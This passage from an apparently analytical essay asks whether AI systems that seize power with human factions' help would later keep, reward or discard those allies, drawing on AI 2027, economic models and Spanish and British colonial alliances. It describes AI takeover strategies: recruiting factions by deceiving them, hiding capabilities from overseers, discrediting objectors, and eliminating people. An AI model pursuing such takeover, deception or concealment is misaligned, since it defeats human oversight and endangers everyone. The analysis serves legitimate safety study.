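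A human autocrat also always needs people. He can replace a general, but he cannot do without an army. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on how dictators try to stay in power and counts the breakdown of a ruler's support coalition among the threats from within. Dictators may even hire loyal people for jobs that require competent ones. An AI system that could run everything with machines would not have to choose between loyal and competent people, so the survival of many dictators' supporters is weak evidence that an AI system's supporters would survive too.

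Dictators' fear of losing power could also make them easier to recruit. A ruler who expects a coup or revolution within a year might accept help from an AI system even if he thought it would discard him after ten years. He would make that decision himself, although his country would have much more to lose than he would.

Impatience alone could lead a faction to join AI systems that will later drop it. Suppose joining gives the faction 15 units of welfare a year for five years and nothing after that, while refusing gives it 10 a year indefinitely. It should join only if it values each year at less than 80% of the year before. If there is a 90% chance that the takeover will go ahead without the faction and leave it with nothing after five years anyway, it should join even if it values each year at up to 96% of the year before. If it were certain that the takeover would succeed without it, it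 would lose nothing by joining, however much it valued later years.

Foreseeing that it would be dropped is therefore most useful to a faction the takeover depends on, because that faction could stop the takeover by refusing to help. A faction that others could replace has much less reason to refuse, although it would also get the worst terms. AI systems could exploit this by persuading each faction that plenty of others had volunteered.

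In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leaders Agent-4 approaches are in roughly this position, because they fear that the United States will leave them behind if they refuse. Only the United States and China have a viable alternative to Agent-4, so other countries have more to lose by turning it down.

A faction might also join planning to leave before its partners stopped needing it. It would have to know when that point was near, and its partners would have every reason to hide this. In another part of his model, Mohseni lets people halt any AI system that they know to be highly capable. If such systems are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them conceal their abilities, including those that mean people no harm. The faction therefore could not conclude from concealment that its partners intended to betray it, or from a modest test result that they still needed it.

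Suspicion could also make the human partner leave too early. Mohseni describes a choice between keeping the present agreement with an AI system and letting the system become stronger and more independent. In his example, people stopped the transition in 65% of the situations he examined when the AI system was indifferent to them, although both sides could have gained from continuing on terms the AI system could not guarantee. When the AI system cared about people a good deal, but not enough, the figure rose to 86%, because the present agreement was so good that people did not want to risk it. A partner on generous terms might likewise refuse to build the last robots. AI systems that expected this would have reason to offer less at the start, or to get the robots from someone who did not know what they were for.

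### Before and after the robots in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is the best-known story of people losing their usefulness to AI, but it involves hardly any partnership. In it, an American company's system, Agent-4, has about as much concern for human preferences as most people have for those of insects. Officials consider that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection, but they think an escape is unlikely.

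In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, the AI system has no need to escape. The American government wants robots for its own reasons, and the AI system plans their construction and discredits people who object. It gains influence over political institutions, and the public trusts it more with each week that passes without treachery. Once there are enough robots, it kills everyone with biological weapons.

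In *AI 2027*, the people who build the robots don't know they are helping the AI system, so it has made them no promise. For about three months at the end, it expands around human settlements and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. The robots have already removed its reason to keep the remaining people alive, but it kills them because they have become "too much of an impediment." A junior partner living on land that its AI allies wanted would face the same danger, unless something other than its usefulness restrained them.

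## The case that human partners would be kept

Victorious AI systems could do something between killing a former partner and giving it everything it was promised. They could let its people survive, let them live in comfort with enough land, energy or income for a good life, or leave them a say in decisions, such as the power to stop a factory from being built beside their capital. A reason to let people live may not be a reason to make them comfortable, and people may be comfortable without having any influence.

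### What keeping a partner would cost

Shulman told Patel that AI systems could argue to a hesitant government that giving their helpers a better deal afterwards "wouldn't be that costly." He was not predicting that the AI systems would be generous, but the argument is probably correct in the long run. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so AI systems that could build solar collectors in space could leave the whole planet to people and give up almost none of the available energy.

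Sparing the human partner would hold the AI systems back most just after the takeover, at about the time the partner stopped being useful. If the AI systems had no industry beyond Earth, and the partner's territory held a tenth of the best sites for factories, leaving that territory alone would put those sites out of reach. The partner would be safer if the AI systems cared little about a delay, or if they still needed it until they had expanded into space.

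Matthew Barnett's post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts. Replying to critics, he argued that as people lose influence, they become easier to eliminate but also less of an obstacle, so AI systems would have less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never interfere with anyone's plans today. If they ran the world's major governments, people who hated their policies might have reason to fight them.

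This removes only one motive for harming people. In *AI 2027*, the AI system kills the last humans because they are in the way of its expansion, long after they have stopped being a threat. Barnett anticipated this problem and admitted that people destroy wild animals' homes without disliking the animals. He thought humans would fare better because they can negotiate and might enhance themselves to keep up. But humans would gain little from negotiating if they had nothing to offer.

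One of Barnett's critics considered an AI system that wants only paperclips. It could make more of them if it could own property, and still more if it could also start a pandemic and get away with it. For such a system, anything it leaves to people is a loss, however small. The critic also described how the terms of a peaceful bargain could get steadily worse as war became less risky for AI systems and people had less to offer, until people were offered a painless death if they did not resist. Both sides might still prefer that to a war.

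Barnett replied that AI systems would create so much wealth that even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AI had never existed. He expected people to have something like a comfortable retirement but acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view. Mohseni's model shows that bargaining alone does not guarantee that outcome.

If keeping a human partner takes few of the AI systems' resources, even a weak reason to keep it may be enough. Suppose that sparing a country would take a billionth of their resources. If betraying it carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing a thousandth of those resources, the expected loss would equal what the betrayal saved.

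AI systems could give up much more by granting their human partners a say in decisions than by supplying them with food and energy. A country that used a billionth of the systems' resources but could veto what they did with the rest would constrain them heavily. The argument that human partners would be kept because they need so few resources therefore supports survival and perhaps comfort, but not a veto.

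### A law that protects everyone's property

AI systems might leave a weak partner's property alone for fear of losing their own. The economist Robin Hanson relied on this kind of restraint in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), where he compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly want neighbors who respect their property. If the same law kept peace among the robots and protected people, Hanson thought, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable but not central place in that world.

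Many readers asked why the robots would not exterminate people. Hanson answered in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that most people could agree to kill or enslave today's retirees but don't. Organizing such a crime would be difficult, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. Doing it once would also make it easier to do again, and everyone would have to worry about being next. A group with many ties to the rest of society would hear about the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. A human faction might lack this last protection, since AI systems could agree on a plan before any person heard of it.

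In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts as a way to limit conflict between people and superintelligence using few resources. Older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to stay loyal. A junior partner might see its promised share as a pension of this kind, earned during the takeover.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (last revised January 2026) applies the argument to people whose labor is completely obsolete. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he agreed with the interviewer that AI systems might do basically all the work while people lived off the land or companies they owned. He also asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, when it could easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks the main reason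 is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards and the economy would suffer, as Russia's did when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921.

The Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the country needed. A human partner that no longer works produces nothing, so seizing its property would reduce output only if AI systems began to fear for their own. Suppose ten equally rich AI systems own 99% of everything and a human faction owns the other 1%. By dividing the faction's property, each system would raise its own share from 9.9% to 10%. The systems would do better to leave the faction alone if the seizure gave each of them more than a 1% chance of later losing everything. If the faction owned a third of everything, that chance would have to be above 33%. Property law would therefore protect a faction with a small share much better than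 one with a large share.

If AI systems agreed on a law that left people out, they might not see an AI that robbed humans as a threat to their own property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares human property to a hen's eggs. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen concludes that he will rob his neighbors. AI systems could likewise respect each other's property while taking everything people owned. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they would not need to judge one another by their behavior.

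Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AI systems can agree to protect only AIs, if they coordinate well enough to safely exclude everyone else, or if a single system no longer needs to coordinate with anyone. But he doubts that they will coordinate perfectly. They would still have private information and struggle to make binding promises, and neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If two systems built a third to enforce their agreement, one of them might hide a back door in it. He also put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, at 5–10%. Without one, he expects AI systems to join the human economy gradually and come to depend on its laws.

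Whether AI systems would keep a human partner depends heavily on whether they think they could ever be in its position. Barnett suggested that today's AI systems might support norms against harming less capable agents because newer systems will one day surpass them, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. That would give them a reason to protect outdated AI systems, but they could do so without protecting people. A human faction would be safer if the AI systems differed so much in ability, origin and allies that the line between AIs and people was no more obvious than many of the divisions among AIs.

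People may also obey laws for reasons that AI systems would not share. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* observes that law can restrain the strong as long as those who hold most of a society's power remain committed to enforcing it. It is unclear whether that commitment comes from features of any group of agents or from human traits such as empathy and conformism. Barnett's critic thought that almost all people have an innate desire to follow their culture's norms, so a norm that survives a few sociopaths might not survive if everyone were one. Barnett thought that people had developed property and contracts because they were useful, and that rational AI systems facing similar problems should adopt similar habits. Another participant suggested that companies and states may be about as ruthless as future AI systems, yet institutions still keep their ambitions somewhat in line with the public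 good. The critic replied that the humans who run companies and states need breathable air like everyone else.

A coalition that had just seized the world would already have broken the existing legal order with its junior partner's help, so the partner could not rely on Hanson and Assadi's hope that AI systems would inherit a working legal order and see no reason to break it. The partner's best claim would rest on the agreement that divided the winnings, because the AI systems' claims against each other would rest on it too. If they broke the partner's part of the agreement, they might have less confidence in the rest. This would protect the partner only if the AI systems relied on the agreement themselves, and a single dominant system would not.

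### Why trade rights would not be enough

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, is often grouped with Hanson's proposal, but its argument depends on people still having something to sell. If AI systems could make enforceable contracts, people might trade them computing power for a cancer cure, and both sides would gain. Billions of such exchanges could make peace worth more to each side than a war that ended trade. Salib and Goldstein do not suggest that the two sides could simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue for the breach.

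Salib and Goldstein's argument, like Goldstein's analysis of war, covers only moderately powerful AI systems, because systems that could reliably overpower people might not need anything from them. They think people could remain useful for longer than many expect, even to systems that outperformed them at everything, because those systems might have better uses for their own time. But they acknowledge that private rights will do little good once people no longer have a comparative advantage. Assadi says this is one of his main disagreements with them, because he thinks people could still be safe if all they did was own property.

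Their reasoning even gives a human partner reason to doubt that it could live on a promised share. They argue that people could not credibly promise AI systems a basic right not to be shut down. Such a right would benefit AI systems roughly as much as it hurt people, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later. AI systems would be similarly tempted to withdraw a pension from a human faction that no longer contributed anything.

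### When a broken promise would cost the winner

AI systems that drop one partner may find it harder to recruit or reassure others. This protects the partner only if the AI systems still want something from others, and if those others would learn of the betrayal and conclude that they could be dropped too.

Assadi gives the example of the Cherokees, who had treaties with the federal government but were still stripped of their lands by the Jackson administration. He argues that this made it much harder for other tribes to take American offers seriously and worsened the costly wars that followed. If he is right, the betrayal hurt the United States, but that prospect did not stop Jackson. The risk to a stronger side's reputation protects a weak partner only if the stronger side recognizes the damage in time and cares about it.

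The end of the takeover would weaken this protection. Suppose A1, the strongest AI system in the earlier example, could gain 10 units by seizing its human partner's land but would then lose 1 unit of cooperation from other parties every year. If A1 values each year at 95% of the year before, the lost cooperation is worth 19 units when it lasts forever, so A1 should keep its promise. If A1 expects to rule alone after ten years, the loss is worth only 7.6 units, and it should take the land. The other parties may foresee this and already trust A1 less, so it would have less of a reputation to protect. A1 has more reason to keep its promise if it can't tell when it will stop needing them.

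The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that informal norms and reputation can settle disputes in small, close-knit communities where the same people keep dealing with each other. Salib and Goldstein, who discuss his finding, think an economy full of AGIs would be too large and impersonal for norms and reputation to be enough. A coalition of a few AI systems and human factions would be more like the communities Ellickson described, at least until one member could do without the others.

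Other AI systems might draw no lesson from the betrayal of a human partner. Those most likely to worry would be the ones in a similar position to the partner. If a coalition included a strong AI system, A1, and a weaker one, A2, then A2 might reasonably wonder whether A1 would treat it any better than the human partner once it was no longer needed. A2 might want the partner kept for that reason, even if it didn't need the partner as a counterweight to A1.

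A faction could try to test its allies by asking for payment in small installments, so that it would gain something each time. But AI systems that planned to betray the faction only at the end would make every earlier payment on time, so a perfect record would be weak evidence that they would make the last one.

### AI systems that care a little

AI systems might keep their human partners because they cared about them. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, points out that an AI system that wanted people to get what they valued would in principle be much better for them than one that merely traded with them. Partners could benefit from this care even with nothing to trade, and they would not need a court or a second AI system to enforce it.

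How much a little concern for people would benefit them depends on the AI system's other goals. Suppose it gives 1% of its concern to people and 99% to its own projects, and each doubling of resources benefits either one by the same amount. It would do best to give people 1% of all resources, which could be an enormous fortune. But if its own projects gained as much from the last unit of resources as from the first, it might give people little or nothing. Mohseni shows that when an AI system's goals are insatiable in this way, keeping people as well off as they were before AI requires nearly perfect alignment as the system becomes more capable. Survival would require less, but it is not assured if the AI system puts a low value on the first resources people receive.

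Assadi thinks most frontier models already have values much closer to his own than the average person's are. If systems like these led a takeover, their human partners might have a good chance of being treated kindly. But his impression is based largely on the moral reasoning that models express, and a system trying to win people's trust would have reason to express the same reasoning. Being willing to take over the world against most people's wishes would also show that a system gave those wishes limited weight, though it might still care whether people lived.

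An AI system that cared equally about all humans would have no reason to give the faction that helped it take over more than it gave the people they had defeated. If it set aside 1% of its resources for humanity and the faction made up 1% of the population, the faction's equal share would be 0.01% of the system's resources. To keep its privileges, the faction would need a system that had some loyalty to its helpers or valued keeping its word as an end in itself.

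AI systems could also care about people in ways the people would not choose. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that human laws give pets and ecosystems limited protection, according to human values and tastes. A dog may live long and comfortably with an owner who loves it, but the owner decides where it lives and whether it has puppies. An AI system that cared about its former partners in this way would keep them alive and comfortable but give them no power.

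### Comfort without a say

People can have secure property without political power. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote in many elections, and that few governments tax such outsiders so heavily that their property becomes worthless. But they attribute this restraint to the gains from dealing with outsiders, which a government would lose if it taxed them too much. AI systems would have no such gains to protect once their human partner stopped contributing.

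A partner without a say would therefore depend on rules that others could change. AI systems could reduce its wealth without openly confiscating its property, by taxing its income, charging it for clean air, or giving it a fixed allowance while the price of land rose. If land prices doubled every year, a fixed allowance would buy about a thousandth as much land after ten years.

Writing the partner's authority into law would probably not be enough to solve this. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice control of all the big decisions and ownership of most of the property. They expect the city's humans to end up with almost all the power, though nobody can say when or how. The human partner would be in a similar position if its vote depended entirely on the obedience of AI systems that could ignore it.

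A human faction might do better by asking for ways to enhance its own abilities while the AI systems still needed it. Barnett thought people might upload their minds to computers or adopt other technology to stay competitive. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unrealistic to augment people enough to compete with superintelligences. Even if the technology worked, the AI systems would have reason to withhold it until the faction could no longer insist on it, because a partner that kept up with them would keep its power to object.

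## What became of the conquerors' local allies

Kokotajlo ended his account of Mexico by noting that the Spaniards later betrayed their native allies and broke their treaties with them. Historians who have read the allies' petitions and council minutes describe a slower and more mixed process, in which some allies governed themselves for centuries while others lost power within a few years.

### Tlaxcala chooses a side

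Tlaxcala was a confederation of four small states east of Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital. Most of its people spoke the same language as the Aztecs, but it had stayed out of their empire for decades. *La República de Los Indios*, an undergraduate thesis by Ocon, says Tlaxcala lost a war to the Aztecs only two years before Cortés arrived, after a blockade that cut off its salt. So when Cortés's envoys proposed an alliance in August 1519, they were offering Tlaxcala help against an existing enemy.

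Tlaxcala's council still hesitated. Maxixcatzin, who ruled one of the four states, wanted to accept an alliance with the Spaniards. The war leader Xicotencatl the younger wanted to attack them, since they might be friends of the Aztecs or become new rivals. The council decided to send a friendly reply while its warriors tried to drive the Spaniards away. If the attack failed, the council could accept the alliance and blame the fighting on someone else.

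The Tlaxcalan warriors gave up fighting the Spaniards after about two weeks. The Tlaxcalans had learned how strong the Spaniards were, but not what they would want after a victory. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors*, published by Oxford University Press, that the two sides understood the alliance differently. Dominant states in Mesoamerica usually taxed other states and left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was beginning to rule its American subjects directly. The Tlaxcalans could therefore have misunderstood the alliance even if they believed everything Cortés said.

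### The siege of Tenochtitlan

Carballo thinks that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies and that Tlaxcala was the most important of them. It supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a refuge. The refuge may have mattered most. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards suffered heavy losses when the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan, and the survivors fled to Tlaxcala. If the Tlaxcalans had turned on them, the expedition would probably have ended there.

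Tlaxcala may have been pivotal in 1520, when the Spaniards had few other allies nearby, but not in 1521, when dozens of towns had joined them. Kokotajlo puts the besieging army of May 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The historian Matthew Restall estimates in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers. Most of the others were subjects of the Aztec Empire. According to the Benson Latin American Collection's *Invasion of Mexico*, Xicotencatl the younger led 10,000 Tlaxcalans, although he had opposed the alliance. If they were Tlaxcala's whole contingent, they made up at most an eighth of the army.

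Many of these towns were ready to leave again. Cortés could not win without his allies, but he had no way to make them stay. At the end of June 1521, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' former subjects then went home. They returned in July, when hunger and smallpox had weakened the city and its defenders were retreating to their last district.

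The city surrendered in August, but Restall argues that the Spaniards were still far from controlling Mexico. Tetzcoco, one of the three cities that had ruled the Aztec Empire, and Tlaxcala were in a position to dominate the region. The Spaniards fought campaigns in and around the former empire for another 26 years, and native fighters still outnumbered them. The Spaniards needed allies for a generation after the surrender, but AI systems might not need human allies for that long.

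### What Tlaxcala asked for and what it got

Nobody recorded Cortés's promises to the Tlaxcalans at the time. *Privilege Campaigning in Tlaxcala* (Smith 2019), a student paper based partly on the work of the historian Charles Gibson, dates the first record of them to 1562, in the minutes of Tlaxcala's council. The Tlaxcalans claimed he had offered to free them from tribute and give them several towns, but only a few conquistadors supported their version. The claim came 43 years after the alliance began, from the people who stood to gain from it, so it is hard to tell how much of a promise Spain broke.

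Tlaxcala spent decades campaigning for its reward. Marshall's *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, another student paper, quotes minutes from 1552 in which the council planned to send a delegation to the emperor with a painting of the conquest, and to ask all Tlaxcalans to pay for the journey. In 1551, as Díaz Serrano notes in *Alteridad y alianza*, the emperor had begun allowing Indians to spend up to three years in Spain pleading their cases before the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies.

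The Tlaxcalans told their story selectively. In a 1953 lecture, *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, Gibson says they apparently did not tell the king that they had fought the Spaniards in 1519. Their painting also left out the help of the Otomi, a neighboring people. Gibson thought other towns had joined the Spaniards in much the same way as Tlaxcala, though with fewer soldiers. Even the Aztecs fought on the Spanish side in later wars. He thought Tlaxcala stood out mainly for its success in exploiting its own history.

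Tlaxcala did very well on paper. Bustamante's *Antiguo Régimen, privilegios y modernidad política* (2016) lists its main privileges. An Indian council governed the province, owned its land and could appeal directly to the king against lower officials. No Spaniard could hold Tlaxcala as an *encomienda*, a grant of the right to a native community's labor and tribute. According to Smith, the Crown added an exemption from tribute in 1585.

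Gibson found that many of the privileges had little effect. The tribute exemption never took effect, and the Tlaxcalans paid every year from 1521. They helped build the cathedral in the Spanish city of Puebla, although another privilege excused them from compulsory work outside their province. Some other privileges were purely honorary, and officials soon stopped observing others.

Tlaxcala did best when its wishes suited Spain. Gibson, whom Marshall quotes, explains that Indian governments cost the royal treasury nothing, needed only a few Spanish officials, kept order and handled the details of collecting tribute. Spain gained by letting Tlaxcala govern itself, but would have lost revenue by honoring the tribute exemption. A strong partner may keep a promise because doing so is useful, rather than because it has resources to spare.

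### Three centuries of erosion and survival

According to Gibson, Tlaxcala still had many Indians around 1550, and most of the region's few Spaniards lived in Puebla. The council was strong enough to protect the province, and its nobles sometimes almost seemed to be exploiting the Spaniards. By 1600 there were far fewer Indians, and Spaniards and people of mixed descent had moved in. They obtained land despite royal decrees, and their cattle damaged native crops. Commoners could no longer pay what they owed the nobles, who then could not pay the Crown's increased tribute. Indian officials went to prison, and the government stopped working for months.

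Settlers could take Tlaxcala's land even while the king in Madrid confirmed its privileges. A human partner might face the same problem if one AI system promised to leave the partner's territory alone but could not, or would not, restrain other AI systems.

The council nevertheless survived. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes Tlaxcalan documents, dated between 1732 and 1808, about royal privileges. Spain put the province under Puebla in 1787, but the king separated them again in 1793 after the council and the Spanish governor protested. The Spanish constitution of 1812 replaced the Indian council with an elected one, which people of Spanish and mixed descent came to control. The Indian council returned in 1815, after the king repealed the constitution. In its last years, before the constitution was restored in 1820, it complained that army commanders in Puebla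 were violating its ancient privileges.

Bustamante cites the historian Andrea Martínez Baracs, who considers Tlaxcala exceptional because it stayed united under an Indian government for so long. She was writing about political survival, whereas Gibson stressed how little the privileges protected daily life, so they may both be right. The benefits went largely to the nobility, although commoners had done most of the fighting. Only nobles could sit on the council, which also blocked attempts by smaller towns in the province to govern themselves. Marshall describes one noble family, the Salazars, who used their Tlaxcalan ancestry to get good careers for many generations.

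Native states that had not been Spain's favored allies often survived too. Lockhart's *Complex Municipalities* observes that such states persisted across central Mexico through the sixteenth century, and in many cases until the end of colonial rule or later. Some lords who had fought the Spaniards kept their positions. The alliance therefore does not fully explain Tlaxcala's three centuries of survival. Tlaxcala's reward for the alliance was whatever it had that its neighbors lacked, such as a council that governed a whole province.

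### Native conquistadors in Guatemala

Other allies of the Spaniards went to Central America as conquerors themselves. The chronicler Bernal Díaz mentioned only 300 native allies on the expedition that left Mexico City under Pedro de Alvarado. Matthew (2015), in *«Por ser valientes»*, uses later testimony to show that many more joined on the way. One Tlaxcalan veteran remembered two or three thousand people setting out on the last stage, and a Spanish witness put the number of allies at about 7,000, perhaps over several campaigns. Matthew suggests that about 4,000 native allies accompanied 300 to 400 Spaniards, or more than ten for each Spaniard.

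Hundreds of the Spaniards' Indian allies stayed in Guatemala, especially in Ciudad Vieja, near the Spanish capital. The Crown had exempted Indian conquistadors from encomiendas and labor drafts in 1532 and confirmed this in 1543. But in 1564 their leaders had to go to court to avoid paying tribute. The governor of Guatemala made them pay while the case continued, and the Council of the Indies ruled against them in 1571. They appealed, submitted a new file in 1573 and won part of what they wanted in 1622, almost a century after the first campaign.

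Their two petitions also show how allies can come to compete for status. By the end of 1564, the first petitioners claimed to represent several groups of Maya allies as well as the warriors from Mexico. After that petition failed, the second left the Maya out, and one of its witnesses called the Indian conquerors more capable than the other Indians of the region. Matthew detects a feeling of betrayal in the second petition's insistent questions. One of the leaders, Francisco de Oñate, had complained that he lost his inheritance in Tlaxcala while looking after Spanish interests in Guatemala.

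The settlers' descendants were better off than the people their ancestors had defeated, but worse off than the Spaniards their ancestors had fought beside. *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew 2012) explains that the colonial system treated these descendants as Indians, but their identity as conquistadors gave them privileges that their Maya neighbors did not have.

### Allies in Peru, Cochin and India

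Pizarro entered the Inca Empire during a civil war and an epidemic. After capturing and killing its emperor, he allied with some Inca generals and ruled through a new emperor, Manco Inca. Manco mainly gave him legitimacy, since many Andeans were more willing to obey an Inca than a Spaniard. Manco had little power, and Pizarro's brothers imprisoned him and demanded gold. In 1536, a little over two years after taking the throne, he escaped and rebelled. Kokotajlo recounts that Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, the capital.

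The Spaniards in Cuzco survived partly because other Andean peoples, including the Cañari, kept fighting for them. Manco had been useful, but the Spaniards could replace him, and they made his half-brother Paullu emperor. Paullu stayed loyal and kept rich estates. The Cañari of Cuzco were later exempt from tribute in return for serving as guards.

Cochin, a small kingdom on India's southwest coast, gave the Portuguese a harbor, access to pepper and a place to build a fort in return for protection from its stronger neighbor, Calicut. The Portuguese badly needed a friendly port, although another one might have served them as well. When Calicut drove out Cochin's ruler in 1503, they restored him. His dynasty outlasted the Portuguese in Cochin and continued under Dutch and then British overlords until the mid-twentieth century, though without real independence for most of that time.

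The English East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India, quickly discarded one of its most important allies. Mir Jafar, a commander in the army of Bengal's ruler, held his troops back at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. The Company put him on the throne as agreed, and he paid it enormous sums. It removed him in 1760 when he could not keep paying, then restored him in 1763 after his successor turned against it. He died in 1765, the year the Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes itself. His family kept the title and an allowance, but the Company cut the allowance by more than half within a decade.

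*The Company's Sword* describes an East India Company army made up mostly of Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, and Indian officers, and stresses the sharp inequality between them and the white officers. The Company paid sepoys wages and had not promised them a share of its conquests, so they were employees rather than junior partners. The Company needed them for a century, but this did not bring them equality. After many of them rebelled in 1857, Britain recruited more heavily in other parts of India.

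The East India Company's allies included Indian princes, who gave up control of their foreign policy and often paid for the Company's troops in return for protection. The Company annexed some of their states anyway, including Awadh, a long-standing ally, in 1856. Many of the remaining princes helped Britain during the rebellion the next year. Britain then promised to stop annexing their states, and more than 500 lasted until Britain left India in 1947.

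| Ally | Was it needed for victory? | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala | Probably in 1520, less clearly in 1521 | By its own account, several towns and freedom from tribute | Self-government for three centuries, with much less power after about 1600 |
| Settlers in Guatemala | Almost certainly | Royal exemptions from encomiendas and labor drafts | Higher status than the Maya, and part of their claim in 1622 |
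| Manco Inca | Useful, but replaceable | The Inca throne | About two years on the throne without real power |
| Cochin | A friendly port was, but perhaps not this one | Protection from Calicut | Its dynasty survived under one overlord after another |
| Mir Jafar | Probably | The throne of Bengal | Two short reigns, then a shrinking allowance for his family |
| Indian princes | Some were | Protection and their thrones | Annexation for some, survival until 1947 for most |

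### Whether usefulness protected them

These outcomes differed partly because some allies remained more useful than others. Britain began treating its princes better after a rebellion showed how much it might need them. Mir Jafar's family lost most of its value to the Company once the Company could collect taxes without it. Tlaxcala's council was most secure when it governed a large population that few Spaniards were available to supervise. These cases fit the expectation that a stronger partner will demand better terms when it no longer depends on the weaker one.

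But the Spaniards began mistreating Manco while they were still ruling through him, and the Company annexed Awadh only a year before the rebellion of 1857, when it badly needed allies. Conquerors can misjudge whom they need, and some of them can profit from abusing an ally that the group still needs, as Pizarro's brothers did. AI systems might make fewer such mistakes, but several of them sharing one human partner could still damage it if each tried to take as much as possible.

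The survival of Tlaxcala's council is harder to explain, because it lasted long after Spain stopped needing Tlaxcalan warriors against the Aztecs. One reason was that the council was useful for governing the province. Another may have been that Tlaxcala could appeal to the king, whose interests differed from those of the Spanish settlers nearby. He could use native communities to limit the settlers' power, and he had his own reasons to uphold privileges that earlier kings had granted. The native allies who settled in Guatemala also asked the Crown for protection, but the Crown took almost 60 years to grant part of what they asked for.

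A human partner of AI systems would have no higher authority to appeal to unless the coalition included a system strong enough to restrain the others and willing to hear the partner's complaints. Mir Jafar's family could in theory have appealed to the Mughal emperor, Bengal's formal overlord, but the East India Company had just defeated him in war, so he could not have overruled it.

### Disease, luck and whose war it was

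Some historians doubt that a small, superior force made these conquests. The Benson Latin American Collection attributes the Aztecs' defeat to rebellious native groups and European diseases, not superior European technology. Smallpox killed people on both sides but crippled the besieged city, and Pizarro also benefited from a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption," then withdrew the concession after reading more history. He could also cite the Portuguese, who succeeded in the Indian Ocean without help from a plague or a civil war.

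Disease explains why the Spaniards won better than it explains why they recruited allies, because they needed Tlaxcala's help in 1519, before smallpox reached the Aztec capital. Disease would also have reduced Tlaxcala's population even if Spain had kept every promise, and a smaller population was less able to defend its privileges. Tlaxcala's decline is therefore weaker evidence of Spanish bad faith than it first appears.

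Choosing famous conquests could also make the method look more reliable than it was. Kokotajlo denied cherry-picking, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and that the conquistadors had few failures compared with their successes. The political scientist J. C. Sharman is more skeptical. According to the London Review Bookshop's summary of his book *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. They expanded largely by deferring to strong states in Asia and Africa, benefiting from disease in the Americas, and controlling seas that land-based powers cared little about. A review in the New York Journal of Books adds that their small forces relied on cultivating local allies.

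If Sharman is right, Europeans usually recruited allies because they themselves were weak, and they often had to settle for a port or a share of trade. That would make the record stronger evidence that outsiders will seek local partners, but weaker evidence that they will use those partners to conquer everyone. European weakness is also a possible reason Cochin survived, since Portugal had too few soldiers to govern much of India even if it had wanted to.

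The records may also overrepresent allies who fared well. Tlaxcala had an active council and spent heavily on petitions, which is one reason historians know so much about it. An ally that disappeared soon after the victory would have sent fewer letters to the king. Gibson even called the royal documents the least trustworthy in the history of Spanish colonization, because petitioners such as Tlaxcala gave the king false information that served their interests.

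Restall reverses the usual view of which side was the senior partner. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his 2003 book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives. Matthew similarly suggests that Spaniards may not have been the dominant actors even in the invasions of Central America. In 1521, the Tlaxcalans might have seen themselves as using about a thousand foreigners to destroy an old enemy.

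If the Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as their auxiliaries, their worst mistake may have been to assume that the Spaniards would stay weak. More Spaniards kept arriving while the native population fell, and by 1600 Tlaxcala could no longer stop them from taking its land. The Spaniards would then be more like AI systems that a country takes on as helpers, believing that it will stay in charge, than AI systems that openly lead a coalition from the start.

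On either interpretation, the cases support the claim that outnumbered outsiders will recruit local groups and that some of those groups will accept. Old local rivalries were often reason enough, and the allies did not need to trust the newcomers much. Nor did the Spaniards side only with one another, despite their common origin. Cortés relied on Tlaxcala soon after defeating a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. But AI systems that could build robots within a few years would have an alternative to recruiting allies, whereas Europeans in the Americas had no way to build soldiers in the numbers their native allies supplied.

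### Conquerors who wanted subjects

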